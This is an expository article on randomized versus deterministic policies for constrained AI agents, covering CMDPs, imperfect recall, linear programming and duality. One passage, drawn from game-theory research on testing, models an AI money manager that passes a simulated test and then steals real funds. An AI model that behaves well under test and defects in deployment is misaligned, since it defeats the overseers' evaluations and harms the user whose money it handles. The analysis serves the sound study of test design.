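# When a safety-constrained AI agent should randomize its actions

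## What it means for an agent to randomize

An agent randomizes when it lets a chance device, such as a coin or a random-number generator, decide which of several actions it takes. Mathematicians have studied the practice since the 1920s, at first for games in which a player loses if the opponent can foresee the next move. Engineers came to it through systems that must do a job well while keeping some harm or nuisance under a limit, such as a computer network that must carry traffic without crashing too often. In *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, Beutler and Ross (1985) proved that, for a broad class of systems with one limit on long-run average cost, the best policy is either a fixed rule or a choice between two fixed rules, made by tossing a biased coin at every step. Randomizing can also help agents with several goals. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*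 (2026) gives an example in which a randomized policy balances two costs evenly, which no deterministic policy can do, and no policy of any kind can then lower one cost without raising the other.

When an agent randomizes, the people accountable for its actions cannot predict what it will do next. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and holds that artificial decision-makers must be predictable. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) calls random action "often prohibitive in practice", especially where safety is at stake. A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), says that if a website chooses at random what each visitor sees, people will ask who is accountable and why they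 saw what they saw, so in many applications randomization is "just too hard to sell". But in the post's worked example, a designer who rules out randomization can lose as much as the whole gap between the best policy and the worst.

### States, budgets and policies

The usual framework for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It divides the agent's work into steps. At each step the agent is in some state *s*, which describes its situation, and takes an action *a* from those open to it. It collects a reward *r(s, a)*, a number for how well the action serves the task, and runs up a cost *c(s, a)*, a number for the harm or risk. Then the world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on *s* and *a* ("Markov" refers to this: how the agent got to *s* makes no difference to what comes next). A budget *B* caps the cost. The designer's problem is to

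maximize E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ *B*,

where E stands for the average over all possible runs, each weighted by its probability. A cap of this form is an expectation constraint. It tolerates an expensive run as long as cheap ones make up for it.

A policy, written π, is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. A randomized policy assigns a probability π(*a* | *s*) to every available action, and the agent draws from those probabilities at each decision. A deterministic policy assigns exactly one action to each situation. Either kind may depend on the whole history of the run. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, reserve the word "deterministic" for policies that depend only on the current state and never change over time. McMahan uses the word more broadly, to include policies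 that depend on the history. This broader sense suits questions of safety better, because anyone who has the record of the run can predict such a policy as easily as one that ignores the history.

For example, suppose a delivery agent carries one parcel per trip and can take either of two routes. The fast route earns a reward of 10 and causes an expected 0.3 minor incidents, such as a clipped mirror or a pedestrian having to step back. The slow route earns 4 and causes none. The operator allows an average of at most 0.1 incidents per trip. Every trip begins at the depot with a parcel to deliver, so the state hardly matters. Always taking the fast route would cause three times the allowed incidents, while always taking the slow route would stay within the limit but earn only 4 per trip and use none of the allowance.

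*Randomized Strategies* (LaValle, 2020) distinguishes between defining a strategy and applying it. The distinction is hard to see with a deterministic rule such as "take the slow route", because anyone who knows the rule already knows what the agent will do. "Heads fast, tails slow" is also a complete strategy, but nobody knows which route the agent will take until it tosses the coin. LaValle also assumes that each draw is independent of the earlier ones, so a run of heads gives no hint about the next toss. The operator can state in advance an average over many trips, but only the odds for the next trip.

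*Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) describes the same step from the agent's side. A driver nearing a stop sign at an empty crossing would like to save time and fuel but worries a little about a hidden patrol car. The driver considers flipping a coin to decide. The options then include not just stopping or driving through, but every possible probability of doing one or the other. If the driver goes through with it, the act depends causally on how the coin lands, and the driver has given up some authority over the act. A driver who is merely undecided, or whose reasons nobody else can follow, has not given up that authority and so has not randomized in this sense.

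### One draw, many draws, and rules that only look random

The agent does not have to randomize at every decision. Under *initial randomization*, it draws one deterministic policy at the start and follows it throughout. Suppose the delivery agent makes 100 trips and tosses a fair coin before each to choose its route. (A fair coin averages 0.15 incidents a trip, which exceeds the operator's limit, but it keeps the arithmetic easy.) The agent will take the fast route about 50 times, and in more than 95% of runs the count will be between 40 and 60. If it instead tosses the coin once, before the first trip, and takes the same route every time, the averages over many runs are still 50 fast trips, a total reward of 700, and 15 incidents. But half of the runs have 100 fast trips and about 30 incidents, while the other half have no fast trips and no incidents.

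The two procedures have the same occupancy measure, which records how often, in expectation, a policy takes each action in each state. Expected reward and expected cost depend only on this measure, so either both procedures satisfy a limit on average cost or neither does. They differ in what the people in charge can know in advance. After a single toss, they can look at the coin and know every later move, whereas with a toss before each trip they can know only the move for that trip.

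With a long enough list of plans, an agent that draws a plan at the outset can match one that tosses at every step in more than averages. An agent that tosses before every trip behaves exactly like one that draws, at the outset, one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible timetables of fast and slow trips. Conversely, an agent that remembers its past can reproduce a single draw between always fast and always slow by tossing on the first trip and repeating that choice ever after. A list of 2¹⁰⁰ timetables is impractical, but *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2025) shows that a much shorter list is enough when only averages matter. It considers processes that end in finite expected time whatever the agent does, with an added condition that rules out policies that drag on too long. To match any policy on *d* expected totals, the agent can draw among *d* + 1 deterministic policies,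 each of which depends only on the current state. For one reward and one cost, that makes three policies. *Splitting randomized stationary policies in total-reward Markov decision processes* gives the exact conditions under which the draw at a single state can be moved to the start of the run while the policy elsewhere stays the same. The word "mixed" has two meanings in this literature. Beutler and Ross use it for a toss at every step, while game theorists often use it for a draw among complete plans.

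Some rules involve no chance but still look random from outside. The most common is the pseudorandom number generator, which most software uses to make random choices. The glossary entry *pseudorandom number generator*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a deterministic process that takes one or more inputs called seeds and outputs a sequence that passes specified statistical tests for randomness. In versions built for cryptography, nobody can predict the output without the seed. NIST similarly defines "pseudorandom" as deterministic but effectively random as long as the inner workings stay hidden. Whether the delivery agent randomizes therefore depends on what the observer knows. An engineer with the seed can replay every choice, which can help auditors, while the pedestrian at the kerb sees choices that are effectively random.

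A hidden detail of the input can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Users had noticed that a large language model could answer the same question differently even when the software was set always to take the likeliest next word. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the way servers process many users' requests together in a batch, rather than to the usual explanation, that parallel hardware finishes its work in an unpredictable order. The size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add up long lists of numbers. Because computer arithmetic has finite precision, that order can change the result: 0.1 plus 10²⁰ minus 10²⁰ comes to 0 or to 0.1 depending on which operation goes first. A far smaller difference can change which word ranks as likeliest, and the text diverges from there. The complete set of requests determines the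 output, but the output looks random to a user who cannot see the other requests. *GYROval* (2026), which presents a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reports that 1,000 runs on a large open model produced 80 different answers, and that all 1,000 were identical after the lab rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer mattered. It estimates that such reproducibility reduces the server's throughput by roughly a third.

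This accidental kind of randomness is a poor substitute for a coin, because nobody has set the odds. If the servers are busier at noon, the agent may favor one answer at that hour, and a person who can flood the server with requests may have some influence over the odds. But a hidden detail with known statistics can replace a coin entirely. For example, the delivery agent could read a clock that counts microseconds and go fast when the last digit is odd. This rule is deterministic because it names exactly one action for each situation, yet it divides the trips just as a fair coin would. Feinberg and Piunovskiy proved a general result of this kind for *atomless* processes, in which no single state ever has a positive probability, as when a state includes a position or a time of unlimited precision. For every policy in such a process, however random, some deterministic policy has exactly the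 same expected reward and expected costs. This result fails with finitely many states and actions, where a randomized policy can do better than any deterministic one. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* relies on the atomless result to justify its search for deterministic policies in continuous settings.

The theorem is less reassuring than it sounds, because a deterministic policy can still be unpredictable in practice. A rule that depends on the last digit of a microsecond clock is formally deterministic, but no bystander can predict what it will do. The people responsible for the agent need to foresee its actions from what they can observe, and a deterministic policy allows this only when it depends on things they can observe.

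### Chance that nobody chose as a policy

An agent's behavior can vary even when it doesn't choose to randomize, most obviously because of chance in the environment. An agent that takes the fast route on every trip will have an incident on some days and not on others, depending on what pedestrians do. Environmental chance and the agent's own randomization both affect the same averages, and the mathematics of a CMDP treats them alike. But the operator can remove only the agent's randomization, by changing a line of code.

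Random exploration during training is deliberate, but its purpose is learning. Icard gives the example of a diner who knows one good dish and will never find a better one without sometimes ordering something else. On the last visit, the diner no longer has that reason to experiment. Engineers often treat an agent's training the same way. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, train an agent with noise and then switch the noise off, because real applications often require a deterministic policy for "reliability, safety, and traceability". The noise can be drawn afresh for each action, or drawn once before a run and added to the policy's parameters, which then stay fixed until the run ends. Switching the noise off changes the policy, so the deployed agent may behave differently from the one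 tested in training. Montenegro and colleagues therefore need to prove that their procedure reaches the best deterministic policy, which they do only under particular assumptions about the noise and the problem.

Language models add another kind of randomness. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a sampling routine draws one. A setting called temperature controls the draw. Low temperatures favor the most likely tokens, and at zero the routine always picks the top one. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) calls this sampling intentional randomness, to distinguish it from variation caused by the underlying hardware and software. The sampling is intentional, but its designers wanted it to produce varied, natural text. Suppose a language model runs the delivery agent by writing the name of a route, and its training happens to have left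 "fast" with a probability of 70 percent. Nobody chose that figure to fit the operator's budget, or for any other reason. If the route is sampled at that probability, the agent will average 0.21 incidents per trip, about twice the limit.

Setting the temperature to zero does not fix this. The same model would then write "fast" every time and average 0.3. Always taking the top choice is a different policy with different averages. *GYROval* cites a small true-or-false test in which lowering the temperature from one to zero changed the expected result from 2/3 to 3/4. Users also can't be sure that the setting has any effect. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment in which language models took a graduate economics exam, the experimenter sent OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a temperature that its model family does not support and got an ordinary answer with no error message. DeepSeek states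 in its documentation that its reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it.

Deliberate randomization, then, requires that someone chose the odds to suit the agent's task and constraints, and that the agent keeps drawing at random once it is deployed. There are five candidate reasons to want it. When a constraint limits average harm, mixing actions may let the agent do better at its task than any single permitted action would. An agent with too little memory to follow a schedule may need to vary its actions at random instead. Drawing among good options may keep an agent from pushing a faulty objective to its extreme. When several people have a claim to something that only one can have, a lottery may treat them more fairly than a ranking. Finally, an opponent cannot exploit a move that he cannot foresee. Randomization also makes work harder for other people. Testers see only samples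 of what the agent might do, auditors must work out whether a strange act was a fair draw or a fault, and someone has to explain to an injured pedestrian that the agent chose its action at random.

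## Why a single rational agent seldom gains from a coin flip

An agent that has no opponent and wants the best average result can nearly always do as well by picking one action as by tossing a coin. Bayesian decision theorists hold that a rational agent assigns a probability to everything it is unsure about and maximizes its expected utility. They allow a coin toss only when two options are exactly equal, and even then they see no gain in it. Anyone who wants an agent to randomize has to explain where the Bayesian argument fails.

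### The argument from averages

Suppose the delivery agent's operator drops the limit on incidents and charges 25 points for each one instead. The fast route is then worth 10 − 0.3 × 25 = 2.5 points per trip, and the slow route is worth 4. Choosing by a fair coin gives an average of 3.25. A coin biased toward the slow route gives more, but the agent does best by always taking the slow route. If the charge is 10 points, the fast route is worth 7, and the agent does best by always taking that one. The routes tie only at a charge of exactly 20, when each is worth 4 points. Any coin then also gives an average of 4, so randomizing does no harm but gains the agent nothing.

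The general argument has the same shape. The agent gives each possible state of the world *s* a probability *p(s)*, and gives the result of taking action *a* in that state a utility *U(a, s)*. If it takes each action with probability δ(*a*), its expected utility is

EU(δ) = Σₐ δ(*a*) · EU(*a*), where EU(*a*) = Σₛ *p(s)* · *U(a, s)*.

This is a weighted average of what the separate actions are worth, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it.

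Icard gives a broader condition. Let *V* be any rule that assigns a value to each strategy, random or not. *V* is convex if a mixture of two strategies is never worth more than the weighted average of their separate values:

*V*(*r*δ₁ + (1 − *r*)δ₂) ≤ *rV*(δ₁) + (1 − *r*)*V*(δ₂).

Every randomized strategy is a mixture of deterministic ones, so if *V* is convex, its value cannexceed that of the best of them. Expected utility satisfies the convexity inequality with equality. Randomizing can be strictly better only if *V* is not convex, and even then it may not be.

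The value function is convex for a Bayesian agent if four premises hold. First, the agent assigns a single probability to each state. Second, it ranks its options by average utility. Third, neither the state nor the worth of an outcome depends on whether the agent used a coin. Fourth, the agent could carry out any deterministic plan in the mixture without randomizing. A limit on average harm breaks the fourth premise because it can forbid the fast route by itself but permit a mixture that includes it. Poor memory also breaks this premise, for a different reason.

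The premise that the coin itself makes no difference fails fairly often in social life. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, imagines a judgmental acquaintance who offers a guest two cookies. He will think her greedy if she takes the large one and falsely modest if she takes the small one, but he approves of people who toss a coin. Tossing a coin therefore serves her better than choosing either cookie outright. Zollman points out that she would do better still to fake the toss and take the large cookie, so she values his belief that she tossed a coin, not the randomness. The premise also fails when an opponent tries to predict the agent's move, or when people care that a scarce good was allocated by fair lottery.

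If someone enjoys tossing coins, a Bayesian can count that enjoyment as part of the outcome and treat the toss as one more action.

### Unclear odds and a taste for risk

It is often hard to settle on a single probability. Zollman describes a traveller choosing between a short trip with a tight connection, which she will miss if the first flight is late, and a long trip with plenty of time to connect. The first flight is late on 20% of days, but the forecast is bad, and in such weather the figure can reach 70%. She scores the short trip at 1 if she makes the connection and 0 if she misses it. Zollman does not specify scores for the long trip, so suppose it scores 0.3 if the first flight is on time, because she will regret playing safe, and 0.7 if it is late, because she will be glad she did. If she trusts the 20% figure, the short trip averages 0.8 and the long one 0.38. She should then book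 the short trip, since choosing by coin flip would lower her average score.

If she knows only that the chance of delay is somewhere between 20% and 70%, she needs another rule. Under a popular one, Γ-maximin, she works out each option's average at the least favorable probability in the range and takes the option with the highest result. The short trip scores 0.3, at a 70% chance of delay, and the long trip scores 0.38, at 20%. A fair coin between them scores 0.44, which beats both. Booking the short trip with probability 2/7 is better still, with an average of 0.5 whatever the chance of delay. The two trips do badly under opposite conditions, so mixing them is a hedge. The value function here is the lowest of several averages, which makes it concave rather than convex. A traveller who judged each option by its best case instead would never gain from a coin.

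Doubt about values has the same effect. Another of Zollman's travellers can take an early flight, which protects his career, or a late one, which lets him see his family in the morning. He has no idea how to weigh his career against his family. Each flight scores 0 under the weighting that is worst for it, but choosing by a fair coin flip scores 0.5 under every weighting.

This exception matters to safety engineers because their estimates of rare harms are often ranges. But the hedge lasts only until the coin is flipped. If it lands on the short trip, the traveller's worst case is 0.3 again, and she would rather have booked the long one. Zollman reports that several defenders of imprecise probabilities have rejected Γ-maximin for broadly this reason.

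The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps the single probability but drops the plain average. In her theory of risk-weighted utility, the agent starts from the worst outcome and adds the gain from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by *r(p)*, where *p* is the chance of doing at least that well. If *r(p)* = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. An agent with *r(p)* below *p* is cautious, and one with *r(p)* above *p* likes risk. Zollman considers two gambles with *r(p)* = √*p*. Gamble A loses 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise wins 2, while gamble B wins 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 2. A scores −10 + √0.9 × 12, or about 1.38, and B scores −2 + √0.1 × 12, or about 1.79. The agent does best by taking A with probability of about 0.517 and B otherwise, which scores about 2.42.

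This agent gains from the coin because it likes risk, and the coin adds risk. For a cautious agent, such as one with *r(p)* = *p*², the value function is convex and no mixture can help. Buchak's theory therefore offers little to a designer who wants a safe agent, since the agents that gain from a coin under it are the risk-seeking ones.

### An agent that cannot remember

Imperfect memory is a much stronger reason to randomize, and it applies even to an agent that is otherwise rational. The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). In Zollman's version, a philosophy professor drives home past two identical barns and has to turn just after the second. Getting home is worth 3. Turning after the first barn gets her hopelessly lost, which is worth 0, and missing both turns means a detour, which is worth 1.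 She is absent-minded, so when she sees a barn she can't recall whether she has already passed one. Her two deterministic policies are to turn whenever she sees a barn, which gets her 0, and never to turn, which gets her 1.

Suppose she instead turns with probability *p* each time. She gets home with probability (1 − *p*)*p* and misses both turnings with probability (1 − *p*)², so her expected utility is

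3*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)².

Expected utility is highest at *p* = 1/4, where it equals 9/8. The gain over never turning is small and depends on getting the odds right, because a fair coin gives 1, the same as never turning. In Piccione and Rubinstein's original example, getting home is worth 4, so the best probability is 1/3 and the expected utility is 4/3.

The professor's policy amounts to a lottery in which she turns at the first barn with probability 1/4, at the second with probability 3/16, and at neither with probability 9/16. Turning at the second barn is worth 3, more than any lottery. She can't follow that plan on purpose, but flipping the coin gives her a 3/16 chance of carrying it out.

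She has to toss the coin again at each barn. If she tossed once in the office to choose between "always turn" and "never turn", her average payoff would be between 0 and 1. A single draw among more complex plans would not help either, because she would have to remember her place in the plan. For this reason, *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) treats fresh draws as the standard choice for forgetful players. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following a 1957 result by the game theorist John Isbell, that a fresh draw can beat every deterministic policy only if the agent may face the same decision twice in one run without recognizing it. An agent that forgets facts but always knows which decision it is making therefore gains nothing from a coin.

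The professor may start to doubt her plan when she sees a barn. Under the plan she always reaches the first barn and reaches the second three times in four, so the barn in front of her is the second one with probability 3/7. Turning now is worth 3/7 × 3 = 9/7. That is more than the 9/8 she expected when she left the office, and Zollman concludes that keeping to her plan would at some point require her to act against her own judgment. But driving on, and then following the plan at any later barn, is also worth 9/7, so she has no reason to prefer turning. The conflict appears only if she assumes that any new odds she adopts will apply at the other barn too. She would then want to turn with probability 5/8. Doing that at both barns would lower her average to about 0.84, which is worse than never turning.

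Piccione and Rubinstein called the conflict a paradox. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry replied that planning and acting involve different considerations but do not contradict each other. The arithmetic supports them as long as the driver treats the choice at the other barn as fixed. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) state more generally that if an agent weighs its possible positions by how often it would be in them, it never gains by departing just once from the plan that was best at the outset.

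Icard also extends the example of the driver at the stop sign. The driver now has 35 signs to pass, each with a 10% chance of a patrol officer. A ticket carries a penalty of 20 points, so driving through a sign adds 2 points on average. Wear on the car compounds, so stopping *K* times adds a total of 1.1 to the power *K* points. With one sign, the driver should stop. With 35, the best plan is to stop at 32 and drive through 3, for a total penalty of about 27.1 points. A driver who can't remember earlier signs can't follow that plan. For this driver, the penalty is about 28.1 points for always stopping and 70 for always driving through, but about 27.4 for driving through at random one time in ten. Randomizing recovers about 70% of the points lost to forgetting, but reduces the total penalty by only 2.5%. The saving also depends on the compounding. If every stop added the same 1.1 points, a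 driver with no memory should stop every time.

The gain can be much larger when an agent has to learn from a long stream of data. In another of Icard's examples, based on work by Hellman and Cover around 1970, an agent watches a coin that lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, both equally likely, and has to guess which. It has only two memory states, one for each guess. The best deterministic agent starts by guessing 99% and switches permanently the first time it sees tails. But even the 99% coin lands tails eventually, so the agent is right 68% of the time after 100 flips, 57% after 200, and barely more than half the time after 500. The best randomized agent also switches when it sees tails, but it has about a 3% chance of switching back each time it sees heads. It stays right about 77% of the time no matter how long the run is. Choosing at random among deterministic two-state agents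 could not match this, because after 500 flips all of them are close to chance.

The deterministic agent is more accurate in short runs. After 30 flips it is right about 85% of the time, compared with 79% for the randomized agent, and it remains more accurate until nearly 60 flips. A designer would need to know how long the agent will run before choosing between them.

Pigeons seem to make a similar trade. Icard describes an experiment in which Armando Machado rewarded pigeons for pecking two keys, left and right, in balanced sequences. When the birds only had to balance single pecks, they learned to alternate. When they had to balance pairs, they learned to peck left twice and then right twice. To balance triples, they would have had to repeat a pattern of eight pecks, and none did. Almost all settled into pecking that was statistically indistinguishable from coin tossing.

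Icard's examples of useful randomness also include a method for estimating how many different customers visit a restaurant in a year without keeping a list. The owner randomly picks a function that assigns each customer a number between 0 and 1, remembers only the smallest number so far, and divides 1 by it at the end of the year to get the estimate. No deterministic method with so little memory gives a close estimate for every possible stream of customers. The owner makes this random choice only once, at the start. The choice provides a guarantee that holds for every stream, but if the owner had a probability for each possible stream, the argument from averages would apply again, and some fixed function would do just as well on average.

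In most of these cases, a little more memory helps more than a coin flip. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out any external aid, but a professor who ties a knot in her handkerchief at the first barn raises her expected payoff from 9/8 to 3. With a counter that goes up to 3, the driver at the stop signs could drive through the first three and stop at the rest.

If the agent has memory, its designer also doesn't have to find the right odds. Tewolde and colleagues show that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 61 such problems through a commercial solver that guarantees the best answer, and it finished only 28% of them. Faster methods, which stop once no small change improves the answer, often did well, but the team also built a problem on which these methods return an arbitrarily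 bad answer.

### Copies and fresh starts

Adding the memory is sometimes impossible or unwanted. Tewolde and colleagues list reasons an AI agent might lack it: privacy rules may require the agent to forget people's data, its parts may run on machines that are out of contact, or many users may run copies of the same program. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) treats the absent-minded driver as directly relevant to an AI agent whose memory is erased, or that knows it is one of several copies in the same state of mind. Like the professor at her two barns, such copies all do the same thing under a deterministic policy, even when it would be better for them to do different things.

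Tewolde and colleagues imagine a recommendation system that runs on many phones and reports back once a day. Its designers want to learn what people like. They learn very little if every copy shows the same item, so each phone should pick its item at random. Serial numbers would also work, with odd-numbered phones showing one item and even-numbered phones another. The copies need to randomize only when they have nothing like a serial number to tell them apart.

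An agent that starts every run afresh doesn't necessarily need a coin flip either. If the value of each run doesn't depend on the others, the best action for one run is the best action for all. With its memory wiped after each trip and a fixed penalty per incident, the delivery agent should take the same route every time. It would need a coin if the trips affected one another, as with the compounding wear at the stop signs, or if the operator wanted the fast route on one trip in three. Even then, numbering the parcels in order would let it take the fast route on every third trip without randomizing.

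Safety testers cause this kind of forgetting on purpose. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) describes an AI agent that will manage a user's money. The user first runs it once in a simulation that it can't tell from reality. If it steals in the simulation, it never gets the real money, and its payoff is 0. If it invests honestly in the simulation and then steals the real money, its payoff is 3. If we assume that honesty both times gives it 1, the payoffs are the same as the professor's, so the agent does best by stealing with probability 1/4 each time. It will then pass the test and steal the real money in 3/16 of cases.

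Here the user should not fix the agent's forgetfulness, because an agent that knew which run was real would invest in the simulation, steal the real money, and collect 3 every time. More testing works better. With two simulated runs before the real one and the same payoffs, the agent's best policy is never to steal. Tewolde and colleagues describe the same effect in a wider class of problems, where repeated tests lead even a badly motivated agent to behave well most or all of the time.

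### Experiments, exploration and harder thinking

The physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom Icard quotes, held that for every randomized way of doing something there is a nonrandomized way that gets better results from the same data but takes more thinking. Bayesians have answers to two apparent counterexamples, which are assigning patients to treatments at random and building agents that explore at random.

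In a medical trial, random assignment guards against hidden differences between the patients who get the treatment and those who do not. A Bayesian replies that an experimenter should balance any difference that might matter, and that a random draw can upset the balance. Icard's example has four participants, two of whom have the only trait that could affect the result. A good design puts one of the two in each group. A random split into two pairs would put them in the same group one time in three, and the experimenter would then learn nothing useful about the treatment. The experimenter may choose at random among the balanced splits but doesn't have to.

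This reply assumes that the experimenter can list the traits that matter. The statistician R. A. Fisher, an early champion of randomized experiments, thought no such list could be complete. *The Power of Noise*, an essay on whether randomness can ever help, similarly argues that researchers often run experiments on things they understand poorly, and that a rule against randomizing makes them pretend to know the answer already. Its only objection to the argument from averages is that people don't always have the probabilities the argument needs.

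Bayesians accept random assignment when the purpose is to convince someone else. A regulator may suspect a company of steering healthier patients toward its own drug, and will trust a random draw more than the company's judgment. The regulator's verdict depends on how the company assigned patients, so the premise that the coin makes no difference is false here. As with the cookies, the company gains from the regulator's trust, not from the randomness. Zollman adds that scientists may have settled on randomization partly as a convention. If researchers could pick any procedure that looked objective, a dishonest researcher could try several and keep the one that favored the preferred result.

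A similar reply applies to exploration. An agent that has a probability for every way its environment might respond can work out in advance which trials to run, and how to react to their results, to earn the most on average. That plan specifies when to try something new, so the agent doesn't need a coin. But finding the plan takes too much calculation for most realistic problems. Picking each option with a probability that reflects how good it looks is a substitute that takes much less. This supports Jaynes, since the random method performs worse but saves thought. Icard draws from this the practical rule that an agent should use a coin when it has no time left to think and the best option it has found involves one.

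Software designers have their own reason to use randomness rather than think harder. They want components that work on any input, and *The Power of Noise* points out that a component tuned to one expected mix of inputs is hard to reuse. Nobody can tell from a single input whether the mix is as expected, and every component that passes data along has to respect the same assumption. Some standard sorting methods therefore make random choices, so that no particular input is reliably bad for them. Jaynes could correctly answer that a designer who knew the true mix would do at least as well without chance, but the designer may be writing for future users and so may not know the mix.

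Jaynes's remark is too strong if taken literally. The argument from averages shows that some deterministic method is at least as good as the random one, not that it is better. It also covers only methods the agent can carry out. The two-state guesser already follows the best policy its memory allows, so more thought would not raise its score. However long the professor planned her drive, she still would not know, when she saw a barn, whether it was the first or the second.

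## How a limit on average harm makes a random policy optimal

If the delivery agent may cause at most 0.1 incidents per trip on average, it does best by taking the fast route with probability 1/3. If it takes the fast route with probability *p*, it causes an expected 0.3*p* incidents and earns an expected 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 6*p*. The reward grows with *p*, so the best choice is the largest *p* the limit allows, which is 0.1/0.3 = 1/3. The agent then earns 6 per trip on average. An agent that had to take the same route every time would have to take the slow one, and would earn 4.

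Always taking the fast route would earn more than any mixture, but it breaks the limit on average harm. The mixture stays within the limit because the slow trips cause less harm than the limit allows, which offsets the excess from the fast trips.

A graph shows the general pattern, with expected incidents on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical. "Always slow" is the point (0, 4) and "always fast" is the point (0.3, 10). The agent can reach any point on the line between them by using a suitably weighted coin to choose between the two policies. Feinberg and Piunovskiy note that in any discounted problem with finitely many states and actions, the outcomes an agent can reach are the convex hull of the outcomes of deterministic policies, meaning those points and everything between them. A limit on average harm cuts this shape with a vertical line at the budget. The best permitted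 outcome is where that line meets the shape's upper edge, and a deterministic policy achieves exactly that outcome only by luck.

### Finding the odds with a linear program

With many states, the right probabilities are harder to find. A choice in one state changes how often the agent reaches the others, so expected reward is a complicated function of the probabilities π(*a* | *s*). It is a much simpler function of the occupancy measure μ(*s, a*), which is how often the agent is in state *s* and takes action *a*. Expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state.

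For runs with no fixed end, theorists usually discount the future. What happens *t* steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as what happens now, where γ is a number below 1. The lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* set out the constrained problem in this form. Written for a reward rather than a cost, the task is to choose the numbers μ(*s, a*) so as to

maximize Σ μ(*s, a*) *r*(*s, a*)

subject to Σ μ(*s, a*) *c*(*s, a*) ≤ *B*,

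Σₐ μ(*s′, a*) = ρ(*s′*) + γ Σ *P*(*s′* | *s, a*) μ(*s, a*) for every state *s′*,

and μ(*s, a*) ≥ 0.

The condition with *B* is the budget. The equations below it, one per state, make sure that some policy could really produce these frequencies. On the left is how often the agent is in state *s′*. On the right is the chance ρ(*s′*) that it starts there, plus the discounted rate at which it arrives from elsewhere, where *P*(*s′* | *s, a*) is the probability of moving to *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*. Every expression is a plain weighted sum of the unknowns, so this is a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves even when it is very large. As Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, explain, the policy then follows by division:

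π(*a* | *s*) = μ(*s, a*) / Σₐ′ μ(*s, a′*).

In each state, the agent takes an action with a probability equal to that action's share of the visits.

Suppose it rains on half of the delivery agent's trips, and the agent can see whether it is raining. The fast route causes 0.1 incidents on a dry trip and 0.5 on a wet one, which still averages 0.3. The program's four unknowns are the fractions of all trips that are dry and fast, dry and slow, wet and fast, and wet and slow. The agent can't influence the weather, so the state equations only require the two dry fractions to add up to 0.5 and the two wet fractions to do the same. The solution is 0.5, 0, 0.1 and 0.4, in that order. The agent therefore always goes fast when it is dry, and goes fast in the rain with probability 0.1/0.5 = 1/5. Dry and wet trips each contribute 0.05 to the average number of incidents per trip, and the agent earns 7.6.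 The best deterministic policy, fast when dry and slow in the rain, earns 7.

The number of constraints explains why the agent randomizes in only one of the two weather states. If a linear program has a best solution, it has one at a corner of the permitted region. At a corner, the number of positive unknowns is at most the number of constraints, not counting the conditions μ ≥ 0. Here there are two state equations and one budget, so at most three of the four unknowns are positive. The agent must act in each state, so each has at least one positive unknown, and at most one state can have two. With *S* states and *M* limits, at most *S* + *M* unknowns are positive, so the policy uses at most *M* more actions than a deterministic policy.

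In *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, Feinberg and Shwartz prove this bound for processes with infinitely many states, where a simple counting argument no longer works. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that the same bound holds for limits on long-run average cost. With *K* limits, the agent never needs to randomize in more than *K* states. An agent with a million states and a single limit on average harm can therefore act without randomizing in all but one of them. But the bound doesn't limit how often the agent visits that state. The delivery agent, for example, is in the rain half the time.

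Feinberg and Shwartz also show that the agent can stop randomizing after a certain step. In the original delivery problem, without weather and with a discount factor of 0.9, the weights of all future trips add up to 10, so a limit of 0.1 per weighted trip allows fast trips with a total weight of 10/3. The agent can take the fast route on its first three trips, which together weigh 2.71, take it on the fourth with a probability of about 0.855, and take the slow route on every later trip. It randomizes only once and earns as much as an agent that randomizes before every trip, but it causes all of its expected incidents in the first four trips. The limit permits this because it covers only the discounted total, though an operator might not have intended that.

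### The price of harm

The charge of 20 points per incident, at which the delivery agent's two routes tie, plays a central part in the theory. Let λ be a price that the agent pays for each incident, and give it a refund for the incidents the limit allows. The result is the Lagrangian,

*L*(π, λ) = E[reward] − λ(E[cost] − *B*).

If each incident carries a penalty of λ points, the delivery agent can score at most the larger of 10 − 0.3λ and 4, plus 0.1λ for the incidents the limit allows. This total falls as 10 − 0.2λ until λ reaches 20, then rises as 4 + 0.1λ. Its lowest value is 6, which is also what the best mixture earns under the limit. The lowest total always equals the best reward possible under the limits as long as some policy stays strictly inside them, a result called strong duality. The penalty at the lowest point is also the rate at which the agent gains from a looser limit. If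 the operator allowed 0.01 more incidents per trip, the agent could earn 0.2 more points, or 20 points per additional incident.

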